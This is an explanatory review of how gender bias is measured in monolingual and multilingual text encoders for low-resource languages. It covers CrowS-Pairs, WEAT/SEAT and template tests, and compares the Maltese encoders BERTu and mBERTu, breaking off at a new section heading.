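# Gender and language bias in low-resource languages: monolingual and multilingual encoders, and whether debiasing transfers

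## Encoders, low-resource languages and the question at issue

A text encoder is a computer model that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. Other software uses these vectors to sort documents, search them or pick out names. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. A monolingual encoder learns from text in one language, and a multilingual encoder from text in many. Speakers of a small language often have one of each to choose from.

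Encoders also pick up stereotypes from their training text, for instance that nurses are women. Most research on measuring and reducing this gender bias concerns English. There is much less evidence on whether monolingual or multilingual encoders are more biased in low-resource languages, or on whether the methods that reduce bias in English also work in those languages.

### Learning from hidden words

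An encoder such as BERT learns by filling in blanks in text. Software hides some of the words in a passage, and the model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability for each blank. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make each hidden word slightly more probable. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025).

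If "her" is hidden in the sentence "The nurse washed her hands", grammar narrows the options to a few words such as "her", "his" and "the", but it doesn't favour "her" over "his". If "nurse" occurs more often near "her" than near "his" in the training text, a model makes fewer errors by giving "her" the higher probability, so training adjusts it in that direction. Training reinforces this social regularity just as it does a grammatical one, because both help the model fill blanks.

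Gender bias is easy to see in a finished model. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* lists BERT's five suggestions for "This man works as a ___" as lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. For "This woman works as a ___", they are nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tracked how such associations form during training. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved copies of it at intervals. For each copy they fitted a linear classifier to separate the vectors of female words (mother, sister) from those of male words (father, brother) with a flat boundary. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of training, reached 68% after two passes through the books, and levelled off just above 92% from about the twentieth pass. The boundary defines a gender direction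 *w*. The inner product of *w* with a word's vector is a gender score, positive on the male side and negative on the female side.

Klein and colleagues then put occupations into short sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the occupation fell on the side that matched the subject's gender. It did so in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype but only 43.7% of those that went against it. They defined the stereotype by the share of women in each Dutch occupation. The model's learned association between an occupation and a gender therefore often outweighed the gender stated in the sentence. The corpus was less than a hundredth the size of BERT's, so the exact rates may not hold for larger encoders.

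### Three routes to an encoder

Developers can train an encoder on a low-resource language alone. The whole vocabulary and all the weights then serve that language, but training requires enough text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), from a project that collects web text and trains open models on it, describes monolingual encoders for nearly 60 languages. The project trained none for languages with fewer than about 250,000 documents in its collection.

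A language can also be covered by a multilingual encoder, which is trained on many languages. Most of the bias research uses two older ones, mBERT (the multilingual version of BERT) and XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa, from 2019). mBERT covers 104 languages and XLM-R covers 100 (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025, *mmBERT*). All the languages share the same weights, so what the model learns from Spanish text can help it with Galician. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it can carry over stereotypes as well as grammar.

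The remaining route combines the two: developers take a finished multilingual encoder and continue its fill-in-the-blank training on text in the small language. Maltese has both an encoder of this kind, mBERTu, which is based on mBERT, and a monolingual one, BERTu. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (Galea and Borg, 2025) compares them. Researchers usually count mBERTu as multilingual, but its last round of training was in Maltese, so its scores may not represent multilingual encoders in general.

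### Sharing one model among many languages

An encoder's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A multilingual encoder has one list for all its languages. Languages with a lot of text tend to fill it, so words from languages with less text break into more pieces. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the same content can take far more tokens in one language than in another.

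Splitting words into more tokens seems to reduce accuracy. *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared its own multilingual encoder with XLM-R on recognising names. The two did about equally well on names that both split into a similar number of tokens, and otherwise the one that used fewer tokens did better. A longer vocabulary list would help, but it takes up weights. The base version of mmBERT, a multilingual encoder from Johns Hopkins University, has 307 million weights, of which only 110 million are outside the vocabulary table.

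Languages also get unequal shares of the training text. If developers sampled text in proportion to what exists, English would dominate, so they commonly draw text from language *i* with a probability proportional to *n*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*τ*</sup>, where *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the amount of text available and *τ* lies between 0 and 1. If one language has 100 times as much text as another, the model trains on 100 times as much of it at *τ* = 1, about 25 times as much at 0.7, ten times at 0.5 and about four times at 0.3. Marone and colleagues lowered *τ* from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 during training and widened the set of languages from 60 to 110 to 1,833.

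More than 1,700 languages therefore entered mmBERT only in the last phase, which made up about 3% of its training. Even this brief exposure raised question-answering scores by 12.1 points for Tigrinya and 15.4 points for Faroese. The percentage gains that Marone and colleagues report imply final scores of roughly 30 out of 100 for Tigrinya and 75 for Faroese. Faroese probably scored higher because the model had already learned Icelandic, a close relative.

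As developers add languages to a model without adding weights, each language gets a smaller share of the model's capacity, and beyond some point performance falls. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. A low-resource language may still gain more from related languages than it loses in capacity.

The HPLT results are consistent with this. For most languages and tasks, HPLT's monolingual encoders did better than mBERT, XLM-R and mmBERT. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) had reported much the same for an earlier set of encoders in 52 languages, compared with mBERT and XLM-R. HPLT also trained monolingual encoder–decoders, which join an encoder to a text generator, and tested whether they gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Averaged over 57 languages, they did so 93.5% of the time,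 compared with 86.8% for the multilingual mT5-base and 91.4% for the far larger mT5-xxl. But the HPLT models also had newer and cleaner training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of languages alone.

All these tests measure language competence, meaning how well a model handles a language, and none of them measures bias.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few test sets, however many people speak it. Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, report the shares of several languages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. In three crawls from 2023 and 2024, English made up 44% to 46% of the archive, Russian about 6% and Chinese 4% to 5%. Indonesian made up about 0.9% and Thai 0.4%, though both have millions of speakers.

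Bias tests are just as scarce. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and counted 376 single-language tests, 30 of them for Chinese. Of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, five had none, including Hausa and Javanese, and another nine, including Swahili and Persian, had fewer than five each.

### Gender bias, language bias and grammatical gender

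Gender bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it treats women, men and people of other genders, or in what it associates with them. It can cause representational harm, when a model repeats demeaning or narrow stereotypes, and allocational harm, when a system distributes jobs or money unfairly. Gamboa and colleagues found that the studies in their review examined only representational harm. They attribute this to a lack of labelled data, which leaves most languages other than English with few systems that make such decisions. Many tests also compare only women with men, a limitation Galea and Borg acknowledge in their own work.

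Language bias means that a model systematically treats text differently depending on its language. It includes weaker competence in small languages and stereotypes carried over from large ones. Weak competence can hide gender bias. Zhou and Lu scored several models on a scale where 0 means a model treats paired sentences about different groups alike. Qwen 2.5, a generative model, averaged 26.4 in Chinese but 13.0 in Thai, a language its developers don't list as supported. Zhou and Lu attributed the low Thai score to poor comprehension rather than fairness.

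Grammatical gender, unlike either of these, is a system that sorts nouns into classes and makes other words agree with them. In Russian, "he spoke" is *он говорил* and "she spoke" is *она говорила*, so the verb marks the subject's gender. Thai and Indonesian have no such marking, and the Indonesian pronoun *dia* means both "he" and "she". A Russian model that links feminine verb forms with women is following the grammar, but if it links women more strongly with nursing than with engineering, it has learned a social stereotype.

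Tests built for English can confuse grammatical gender with social stereotype, because English gives most occupations a single form. Dutch often has a general form and a female one, such as *verpleger* and *verpleegster* for a nurse. In sentences about women in male-dominated occupations, Klein and colleagues found that the occupation's vector fell on the female side of their gender direction 83% of the time if the word had a female ending, and 9% if it did not. A test that used only the female forms would make the model look nearly free of the stereotype. Klein and colleagues caution that their single gender direction mixes grammar with social association.

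In a multilingual encoder, the mixing may cross languages. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, searched mBERT for the changes in its weights that separate pairs such as "he" and "she". The changes for these English pronouns were partly associated with those for masculine and feminine articles in German. Drechsel and Herbold had no control comparison and call the pattern a hypothesis.

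Gender bias also affects the translation of languages without grammatical gender, such as Basque. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) tested how translation systems render neutral Basque occupation words in Spanish and French, where the systems have to choose a gender. They concluded that gender bias remains deeply rooted in these systems.

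### Encoders since 2025

Encoders remain the usual choice for classifying and retrieving text where speed matters. They typically have under a billion parameters and perform well for their size. The small version of mmBERT, with 140 million parameters, scored 73.6% on a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, while Gemma 3 270M, a generative model with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 69.0%. Matching job titles is one use in which gender bias could affect people directly. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compared the rankings that models returned for the masculine and feminine forms of the same titles and found gender bias in every model it tested.

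Several multilingual encoders were released in 2025, after years with few new ones. EuroBERT covers 15 languages, most of them widely spoken, and comes in sizes from 210 million to 2.1 billion parameters. mmBERT followed in September and the latest HPLT encoders in November. Their developers tested EuroBERT and mmBERT on tasks such as retrieval and classification, and the HPLT encoders on grammar and named-entity recognition. None of these evaluations covered gender bias.

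Outside researchers do not seem to have filled the gap for EuroBERT or mmBERT. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) examined how EuroBERT and the German encoder ModernGBERT handle German articles, but did not examine stereotypes. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, from November 2025, still studied BERT and closely related models. Most of what researchers know about gender bias in encoders for small languages therefore comes from older models, and the newer ones may behave differently.

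For someone choosing an encoder for a small language, this leaves two questions. The first is whether a monolingual or a multilingual encoder is more biased. A multilingual encoder may be more biased because it brings in stereotypes from English, or less biased because it handles the small language too poorly to reproduce the local ones. The second is whether reducing an encoder's gender bias with English data also reduces it in Maltese or Thai. Gamboa and colleagues found that multilingual research rarely extends to reducing bias, and building word lists and test sentences for every language takes native speakers and time.

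## How gender bias is measured in an encoder

Researchers can measure gender bias in an encoder using the probabilities it assigns to masked words or the vectors it produces. CrowS-Pairs uses probabilities to compare pairs of nearly identical sentences, while template tests compare the probabilities of words that could fill a single blank. WEAT and SEAT compare vectors. All of these tests were first developed for English, and several work badly in languages with a different grammar.

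### Comparing two sentences

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of English sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words that identified the group. Five other workers checked each pair, and a pair stayed in the set if at least three of the six people involved accepted it. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, and 262 of them concern gender. In one pair, a sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male".

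Simply comparing the probabilities of the two sentences would be misleading. "John" is more common in training text than "Shaniqua", so a sentence about John tends to get a higher probability whatever it says about him. Nangia and colleagues therefore divide the tokens of a sentence *S* into *M*, the ones that differ between the two versions, and *U*, the ones they share. Software hides the shared tokens one at a time, leaves everything else visible, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the encoder assigns to the hidden tokens:

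score(*S*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> | the rest of *U*, *M*)

Researchers call this sum a pseudo-log-likelihood. It only approximates the log-probability of the shared words, because the encoder predicts each one from all the other words, including later ones.

In the pair "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot", the shared tokens are "talk", "a" and "lot" (leaving out the full stop), so each sentence needs three predictions. The probabilities below are invented.

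| Hidden token | Probability with "Women" | Probability with "Men" |
|---|---|---|
| talk | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| lot | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Sum of natural logarithms | −4.02 | −4.37 |

The sentence about women has the higher sum, so this encoder favours the stereotype on this pair. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs on which the encoder favours the stereotype.

An encoder with no preference would favour the stereotyped sentence in about half the pairs, so the neutral score is 50. An encoder that scores 48 favours the less stereotyped sentence in 52% of pairs, which puts it as far from neutral as one that scores 52. Encoders should therefore be compared by their distance from 50. *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* (Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, 2024) translated the pairs into Maltese and six other languages. In Maltese, mBERT scored 52.5 and XLM-R 48.1 across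 all kinds of bias. These scores differ by 4.4 points, but their distances from 50 are 2.5 and 1.9.

The score also doesn't measure how strongly an encoder favours a sentence. A gap of 0.35 between the sums, as in the table, counts the same as a gap of 0.01 or 5. An encoder can therefore score 50 because it has large preferences that cancel out, or because it handles the language badly and guesses almost at random. Nangia and colleagues point out that in an unbiased model the gaps should also cluster around zero. Of the three English encoders they tested, BERT scored 60.5 on all pairs and 58.0 on the gender pairs, RoBERTa scored 64.1 and 57.3, and ALBERT scored 67.0 and 64.9. The encoders with higher overall scores also tended to have larger gaps when they favoured the stereotype.

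### How much of a score is chance

With a few hundred pairs, chance can move a score by several points. The standard error in percentage points is 100 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true proportion and *n* is the number of pairs, or about 50/√*n* when *p* is near 0.5. An encoder with no preference either way would score within roughly two standard errors of 50 about 95% of the time.

The table gives these ranges for the English pairs and for the French version by Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022), in *French CrowS-Pairs*.

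| Test set | Pairs | Standard error | 95% range for a neutral encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, all | 1,508 | 1.3 | 47.5 to 52.5 |
| English, gender | 262 | 3.1 | 43.9 to 56.1 |
| French, all | 1,677 | 1.2 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
| French, gender | 321 | 2.8 | 44.5 to 55.5 |

BERT's score of 58.0 on the English gender pairs is slightly outside its range. On the French gender pairs, the three French encoders and mBERT scored between 47.7 and 54.8, all inside the range, so these results don't establish a gender preference in any of them. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but several may repeat the same stereotype.

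Comparing two encoders on the same pairs requires a different calculation because their errors are related. An oddly worded pair may push both the same way. The informative pairs are the ones on which the encoders disagree.

The same gap between two encoders' scores may or may not be good evidence of a difference in bias, depending on how many pairs they disagree on. Suppose encoder A favours the stereotype in 152 of the 262 English gender pairs (58.0%) and encoder B in 142 (54.2%). If they disagree on only 20 pairs, A favours the stereotype in 15 of them and B in five. If the encoders were equally biased, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so this is good evidence of a difference. If they disagree on 100 pairs, the split is 55 to 45, and one at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time, so this is not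 good evidence.

This is McNemar's test, which needs the result for every pair. Someone with only the two percentages would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the difference would then be about 4.4 points, and the 3.8-point gap would look like noise in both cases.

Névéol and colleagues used t-tests to check whether the differences between their scores were significant. On the full French set, they found no significant difference between FlauBERT, a French encoder that scored 53.7, and either FrALBERT (55.9) or mBERT (50.9). They also reran the original English experiment with newer software and got 65.4 for RoBERTa, compared with the 64.1 that Nangia and colleagues reported. A gap of about a point between scores from different papers may therefore not reflect a difference between the encoders.

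### Comparing vectors with WEAT and SEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, adapts a psychological test by replacing people's reaction times with similarity between vectors. WEAT needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, such as men's and women's names, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as career words and family words.

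The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, set it out, the association of a target word *t* is its average similarity to the words in *A* minus its average similarity to the words in *B*:

*s*(*t*, *A*, *B*) = mean<sub>*a* in *A*</sub> cos(*t*, *a*) − mean<sub>*b* in *B*</sub> cos(*t*, *b*)

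The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words together:

*d* = (mean<sub>*x* in *X*</sub> *s*(*x*, *A*, *B*) − mean<sub>*y* in *Y*</sub> *s*(*y*, *A*, *B*)) / SD<sub>*w* in *X* and *Y*</sub> *s*(*w*, *A*, *B*)

Here is an example with four names and invented similarities.

| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | Association *s* |
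|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

The men's names average 0.15 and the women's −0.10, a difference of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.135, so *d* is about 1.86. With groups of equal size, *d* can be at most 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce the result. Software repeatedly shuffles the target words into two new groups of the same size and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. Real tests use longer lists, but four names allow only six groupings, so even this large effect would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck.

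An effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, regardless of how strong the associations are. If every association in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.86. An encoder with weak but consistent associations can therefore have the same effect size as one with strong associations.

WEAT was designed for older models that give each word one fixed vector. Lauscher and Glavaš translated its word lists into six languages and applied them to models of this kind. Their results show that scores can vary widely with the training method and the choice of words. One test measures whether science words lie closer to male terms than arts words do. On English Wikipedia, the effect was 1.30 with fastText training and 0.39 with CBOW training. In Turkish, the science test gave 1.72, but replacing the science words with mathematics words gave −0.88, which indicates the opposite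 bias.

An encoder gives a word a different vector in each sentence. SEAT (May et al., 2019) therefore puts each word into a short, plain sentence such as "This is Lisa" and applies the WEAT formulas to one vector for the whole sentence. For BERT, this vector comes from a special marker at the start of the sentence (Delobelle, Tokpo et al., 2022, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*). Other researchers have used the vector of the target word itself, or the average of several layers.

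### Filling in templates

A template is a sentence with a slot for a group and a blank for the encoder to fill, such as "X works as a ___". A researcher puts words for men and words for women into the slot and compares what the encoder predicts. DisCo, a test from 2020, compares the encoder's three most probable words for each group and counts a difference between the groups as a sign of bias.

BERT's job suggestions in the Hugging Face documentation would score as strongly biased on this test, because the top three for the man and the top three for the woman don't overlap. But "waitress", one of the woman's three, is partly a matter of vocabulary. "Waiter" is also among BERT's five suggestions for the man, so the test counts the same job as two different answers. This is a bigger problem in languages where most job titles have masculine and feminine forms.

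Other tests supply the job and hide the gendered word. For "___ is a doctor", Delobelle and colleagues report that BERT gives "He" a probability of 62% and "She" 32%. Some of that gap may arise because "he" is more common than "she" at the start of sentences in general. The log probability bias score, which Kurita and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for this by hiding the job as well and measuring the probabilities again. The score for each pronoun is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the job visible to its probability with the job hidden.

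The correction can reverse a result. Suppose BERT gave "he" 50% and "she" 20% with the job hidden (these two figures are invented). The word "doctor" would then multiply the probability of "he" by 1.24 and that of "she" by 1.6, so the corrected probabilities would link doctors with women even though the raw ones link them with men.

A study of the Dutch encoder RobBERT measured the model's general tendency to predict male pronouns, which the log probability bias score treats as background and removes. It did not count links between pronouns and particular job nouns as bias, on the assumption that Dutch grammar would produce them. In German, another template test gave very similar scores for male and female occupations. Delobelle and colleagues report that the German gender system probably explains this, so the similar scores aren't evidence that the encoder was free of stereotypes.

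### Faults in the English pairs

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) lists faults in CrowS-Pairs and three similar test sets. Névéol and colleagues found many of the same faults when they translated CrowS-Pairs into French, and counted three kinds.

In 64 pairs, a second change altered the meaning. In one pair, "Women always get into situations" became "Men don't always get into situations". The added "don't" makes it impossible to tell whether an encoder responds to the gender or to the negation. Another 64 pairs mixed two kinds of bias, as when "poor" in one sentence became "white" in the other. In 22 more, the wording changed without affecting the meaning. In total, 150 pairs were faulty, or about 10%.

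Fort and colleagues later applied a stricter rule and found 275 English pairs that differed in more than one token. They could repair 272 of these, for example by replacing "a wedding of two women" and "a wedding of a man and a woman" with "a lesbian wedding" and "a straight wedding".

Some sentences are also doubtful as stereotypes. One, which says that Marie was scared of a spider and shrieked, draws on the idea that women fear spiders but could equally describe something that happened to one person. Névéol and colleagues asked French-speaking volunteers to sort translated sentences by type of bias. The volunteers judged 18% of the sentences irrelevant to any type and put only half in exactly the same category as the original. Névéol and colleagues argue that a consistent preference across many such sentences is evidence of bias, even though a single sentence is not.

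Correcting the pairs seems to change the overall score less than the list of faults would suggest. Névéol and colleagues saw little difference between the English encoders' scores on the original and corrected pairs. They did not publish that comparison for gender alone, where any effect would be harder to see because there are fewer pairs.

### When grammar changes the sentence

CrowS-Pairs needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, which are easy to write in English but often impossible in French. "Women talk a lot" could become *Les femmes sont bavardes* ("Women are talkative"), but the version about men, *Les hommes sont bavards*, also changes the adjective. If each word is one token, the two sentences share only *Les* and *sont*. The scoring formula covers only shared tokens, so the encoder never has to predict the word that expresses the stereotype. Névéol and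 colleagues avoided this with a phrase that is the same for both genders, *parlent à tort et à travers* (roughly, "talk without thinking").

A paraphrase like this is not always possible. Fort and colleagues found 252 French pairs that differed in more than one token, and grammar prevented them from repairing 75, compared with just one pair in English. They had similar problems with articles, pronouns and adjectives in German and Italian. French articles can also change before a vowel sound, so *l'adolescente* ("the teenage girl") and *la retraitée* ("the retired woman") need different forms of the article even though both nouns are feminine.

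Finnish has the reverse problem because its pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" both translate to *Hän oli arka*, which leaves no pair to compare. According to the survey by Gamboa and colleagues, researchers have replaced such pronouns with names or with words like "man" and "woman", and in some cases have dropped the pairs. Both approaches change the test, since names convey more about a person than pronouns do, and the remaining pairs may cover different stereotypes.

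Job nouns make results from all three families of test hard to interpret. In Icelandic, the masculine noun *hjúkrunarfræðingur* is the usual word for a nurse of any gender, though a feminine word, *hjúkrunarkona*, also exists. If an encoder links the masculine word with men, we can't tell from the score whether the cause is grammar or a stereotype. Klein and colleagues found in Dutch that the form of the word can matter more than the stereotype.

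Lauscher and Glavaš included both the masculine and feminine forms in their word lists wherever a translation was marked for gender, such as *Freund* and *Freundin* for "friend" in German. This keeps a list from leaning towards one gender just because a dictionary gives the masculine form first, but it also makes the lists unequal in length. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended WEAT to 24 languages and therefore based its permutation test on the average association in each group instead of the sum used in the original test.

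Test sets designed for gendered languages from the start avoid some of these repairs. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) introduced one with 3,565 handmade samples for English and nine Slavic languages, including Belarusian and Slovenian. Most of these Slavic languages had few bias tests before. However, *EuroGEST* (2025) points out that developers don't consistently test widely used multilingual models for bias in every language the models support.

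### American names and translated stereotypes

Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the original pairs, often using names to signal a group. Névéol and colleagues had to change names in 361 of the 1,508 pairs. They marked another 24 as specific to American culture and 17 as untranslatable. Keeping a name can change what a sentence tests. For example, they cite earlier work that found "Amy", an ordinary name in American English, associated with the upper class in Spanish.

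The versions of WEAT in other languages have a similar weakness. Lauscher and Glavaš dropped the tests that relied on distinctively American names but kept English first names such as Paul and Lisa, because these also occur in text in other languages. The test with those names gave its largest effects in Russian (1.87) and Turkish (1.85), so they concluded that these two had the highest gender bias of the seven languages. But in Turkish text, people named Paul or Lisa are presumably usually foreigners, so the Turkish result may reflect translated films and foreign biographies more than attitudes to Turkish men and women.

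Some gender stereotypes carry over to other languages better than others. Fort and colleagues translated one stereotype, that women can't drive, directly into all eight of their other languages, but Névéol and colleagues thought that the link between women and shoe shopping was weaker in France than in the United States. The number of usable pairs also varies, from 1,442 in Arabic to 1,677 in Maltese. So if one encoder scores 55 in one language and another scores 52 in a different language, the first isn't necessarily more biased. Encoders are much easier to compare when they are tested on the same pairs in the same language.

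Volunteers also contributed stereotypes of French origin, from which Névéol and colleagues made 210 pairs. mBERT scored higher on these pairs (57.1) than on the translated ones (50.2), while FlauBERT scored lower (47.2, compared with 54.4). With only 210 pairs, each difference is just under two standard errors, so the results are suggestive at most. If the differences are real, a translated test could make a multilingual encoder look more neutral than it is and change its ranking against a monolingual one.

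Machine translation is cheaper, but researchers disagree about whether it is good enough. Névéol and colleagues advise against it even as a first draft, because so many sentences need rewording to keep the pairs closely matched. Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, used it for German, French, Italian and Spanish and had fluent speakers check a sample. On average, reviewers judged 50 of the better service's 58 translations correct and found that 48 kept the same bias as the English. But their judgements varied a good deal. The Spanish reviewer saw no bias in 16 of the 58, while the Italian reviewer saw some in all of them.

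Translation quality can shift a score in either direction. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, human translations gave larger effects than Google Translate more often than smaller ones, which suggests that poor translations can hide bias. But in German, the machine-translated lists gave a significant gender effect, which was no longer significant once the lists used human translations, included both gendered forms and added some words specific to German.

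Readers often can't tell how a test set's makers dealt with such problems. Gamboa and colleagues looked at 124 test sets and found that 45 came with an explicit account of cultural differences. For another 65, the only sign of cultural awareness was that people from the culture had taken part. The remaining 14 showed no sign of it.

### Who counts as a gender

Every test of gender bias relies on a proxy, a kind of word that stands for a group. Gamboa and colleagues list five: names, pronouns, identity words such as "female", family roles such as "mother", and grammatical forms such as the Spanish *ingeniero* and *ingeniera* for an engineer. Their survey found that 92 of 106 multilingual studies looked at sexism, but the studies did not all use the same proxies. Two studies of gender bias in the same language can therefore measure different things, especially if one uses names, which also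 suggest age, class and nationality.

Most of the studies cover only two genders. Gamboa and colleagues counted 72 that used only male and female terms, 18 that included non-binary people and eight that included transgender people. Test design contributes to this, since the WEAT formula compares exactly two target groups. An encoder could get a perfect score on such a test and still be biased against non-binary people.

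### Whether the measures agree

Tests of gender bias don't seem to all measure the same underlying property, so an encoder that looks biased on one may not look biased on another. Delobelle and colleagues compared measures for BERT and similar encoders and found many of them incompatible. Results depended heavily on the template, the word lists and the method of extracting a vector.

Part of their study compared eleven templates that were supposed to be neutral and therefore interchangeable. When the vector came from the marker at the start of the sentence, as in SEAT, correlations between templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78. A negative correlation means encoders that looked more biased with one template tended to look less biased with the other. Agreement was better with the target word's vector. Some pairs of templates correlated at 0.97, but others still showed no relationship.

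Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the sentence-start vector worked poorly for WEAT because it barely changed when the words did. They preferred averaging over all of BERT's layers. For Chinese and Japanese, vectors from BERT's inner layers showed strong positive effects, but fixed word vectors showed mixed or negative ones. Even the direction of the reported bias may depend on which vectors are used, which papers often mention only in passing.

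None of these tests measures what happens when someone uses the encoder for a task. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues examined 19 models and found that bias in the model itself does not necessarily correlate with bias in applications (*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*). Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) found no correlation across widely used models (*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*). They argue that no correlation should be expected, because a model can contain stereotyped associations and still perform equally well for every group.

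Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding vector-based measures such as SEAT and testing for fairness in actual tasks. Few researchers outside English have been able to follow that advice because they lack labelled data. Gamboa and colleagues found only eight multilingual studies that measured bias through performance on a task. For most small languages, the choice between a monolingual and a multilingual encoder still depends on stereotype scores, and a different test could reverse the two encoders' ranking.

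## Stereotype tests on existing monolingual and multilingual encoders

In Maltese, the monolingual encoder looks more biased than the multilingual one on CrowS-Pairs but not on SEAT. Galea and Borg ran both tests on BERTu, which was trained only on Maltese, and on mBERTu, which is mBERT further trained on Maltese. They concluded that monolingual models are more biased. Similar studies of other languages only partly support that conclusion, and several that seem relevant did not compare monolingual and multilingual encoders.

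### The two Maltese encoders

In *Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language*, Micallef, Gatt and colleagues (2022) trained both encoders, BERTu and mBERTu, on the same collection of about 467 million Maltese tokens. European Union documents and laws make up half of it, and much of the rest comes from parliament and government. BERTu started from random weights with a vocabulary of 52,000 tokens and trained for a million steps. mBERTu started from the weights of mBERT, whose 104 languages don't include Maltese, and trained for 250,000 steps. Micallef and colleagues kept mBERT's vocabulary but filled 99 unused slots with Maltese tokens.

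BERTu and mBERTu handle Maltese about equally well. In identifying grammatical links between words, BERTu scored 88.1 and mBERTu 87.9, while mBERT without the extra training scored 77.2. In classifying comments as positive or negative, they scored 79.0, 76.8 and 56.0 respectively. BERTu's leads over mBERTu were not statistically significant. If mBERTu shows less bias than BERTu, poor performance in Maltese is unlikely to be the reason.

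Galea and Borg also tested BERT and mBERT in English for comparison. For SEAT, they averaged the results of six tests that compare men and women on career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. They machine-translated the tests into Maltese and, as native speakers, corrected the translations themselves.

| Encoder | Kind | Test language | CrowS-Pairs score | Average SEAT effect size |
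|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Monolingual | English | 60.50 | 0.620 |
| mBERT | Multilingual | English | 52.53 | 1.030 |
| BERTu | Monolingual | Maltese | 55.40 | 0.530 |
| mBERTu | Multilingual | Maltese | 51.20 | 0.540 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the multilingual encoder is closer to the neutral score of 50 in both languages. On SEAT, mBERT has a much larger effect than BERT in English, but the two encoders differ by only 0.01 in Maltese. Galea and Borg acknowledge mBERT's high SEAT score, but their general conclusion follows the CrowS-Pairs results.

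### Nine kinds of bias in one score

The CrowS-Pairs scores almost certainly cover all nine kinds of bias in the test, not just gender. Galea and Borg describe a nine-category set and don't mention selecting the gender pairs. Their score for English BERT, 60.50, matches the 60.5 that Nangia and colleagues found for all pairs, not the 58.0 they found for gender. No encoder could score 60.5 on the 262 English gender pairs, because 158 stereotyped choices give 60.3 and 159 give 60.7.

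Probably only about a fifth of the Maltese pairs concern gender, as in the French set of the same size. The rest concern race, religion, disability and so on. BERTu's higher score could therefore come from those other pairs, and it may be no more biased about gender than mBERTu. Only SEAT, of the study's two measures, is specific to gender, and the two encoders are level on it.

The CrowS-Pairs gap between BERTu and mBERTu is probably not due to chance. With this many pairs, a neutral encoder would score between 47.6 and 52.4; BERTu is outside that range and mBERTu is inside it. The gap of 4.2 points means BERTu scored the stereotypical sentence higher in about 70 more pairs than mBERTu did. Even if the two encoders gave different results on half of all pairs, as they would if both chose at random, a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. On 320 gender pairs, the same gap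 would amount to 13 pairs, and chance would produce it about 30% of the time.

SEAT effect sizes can change with the template and the choice of vector, so the tie on SEAT isn't strong evidence that the encoders are equally biased about gender either, and the study doesn't settle whether they are.

### Job suggestions and plots of word vectors

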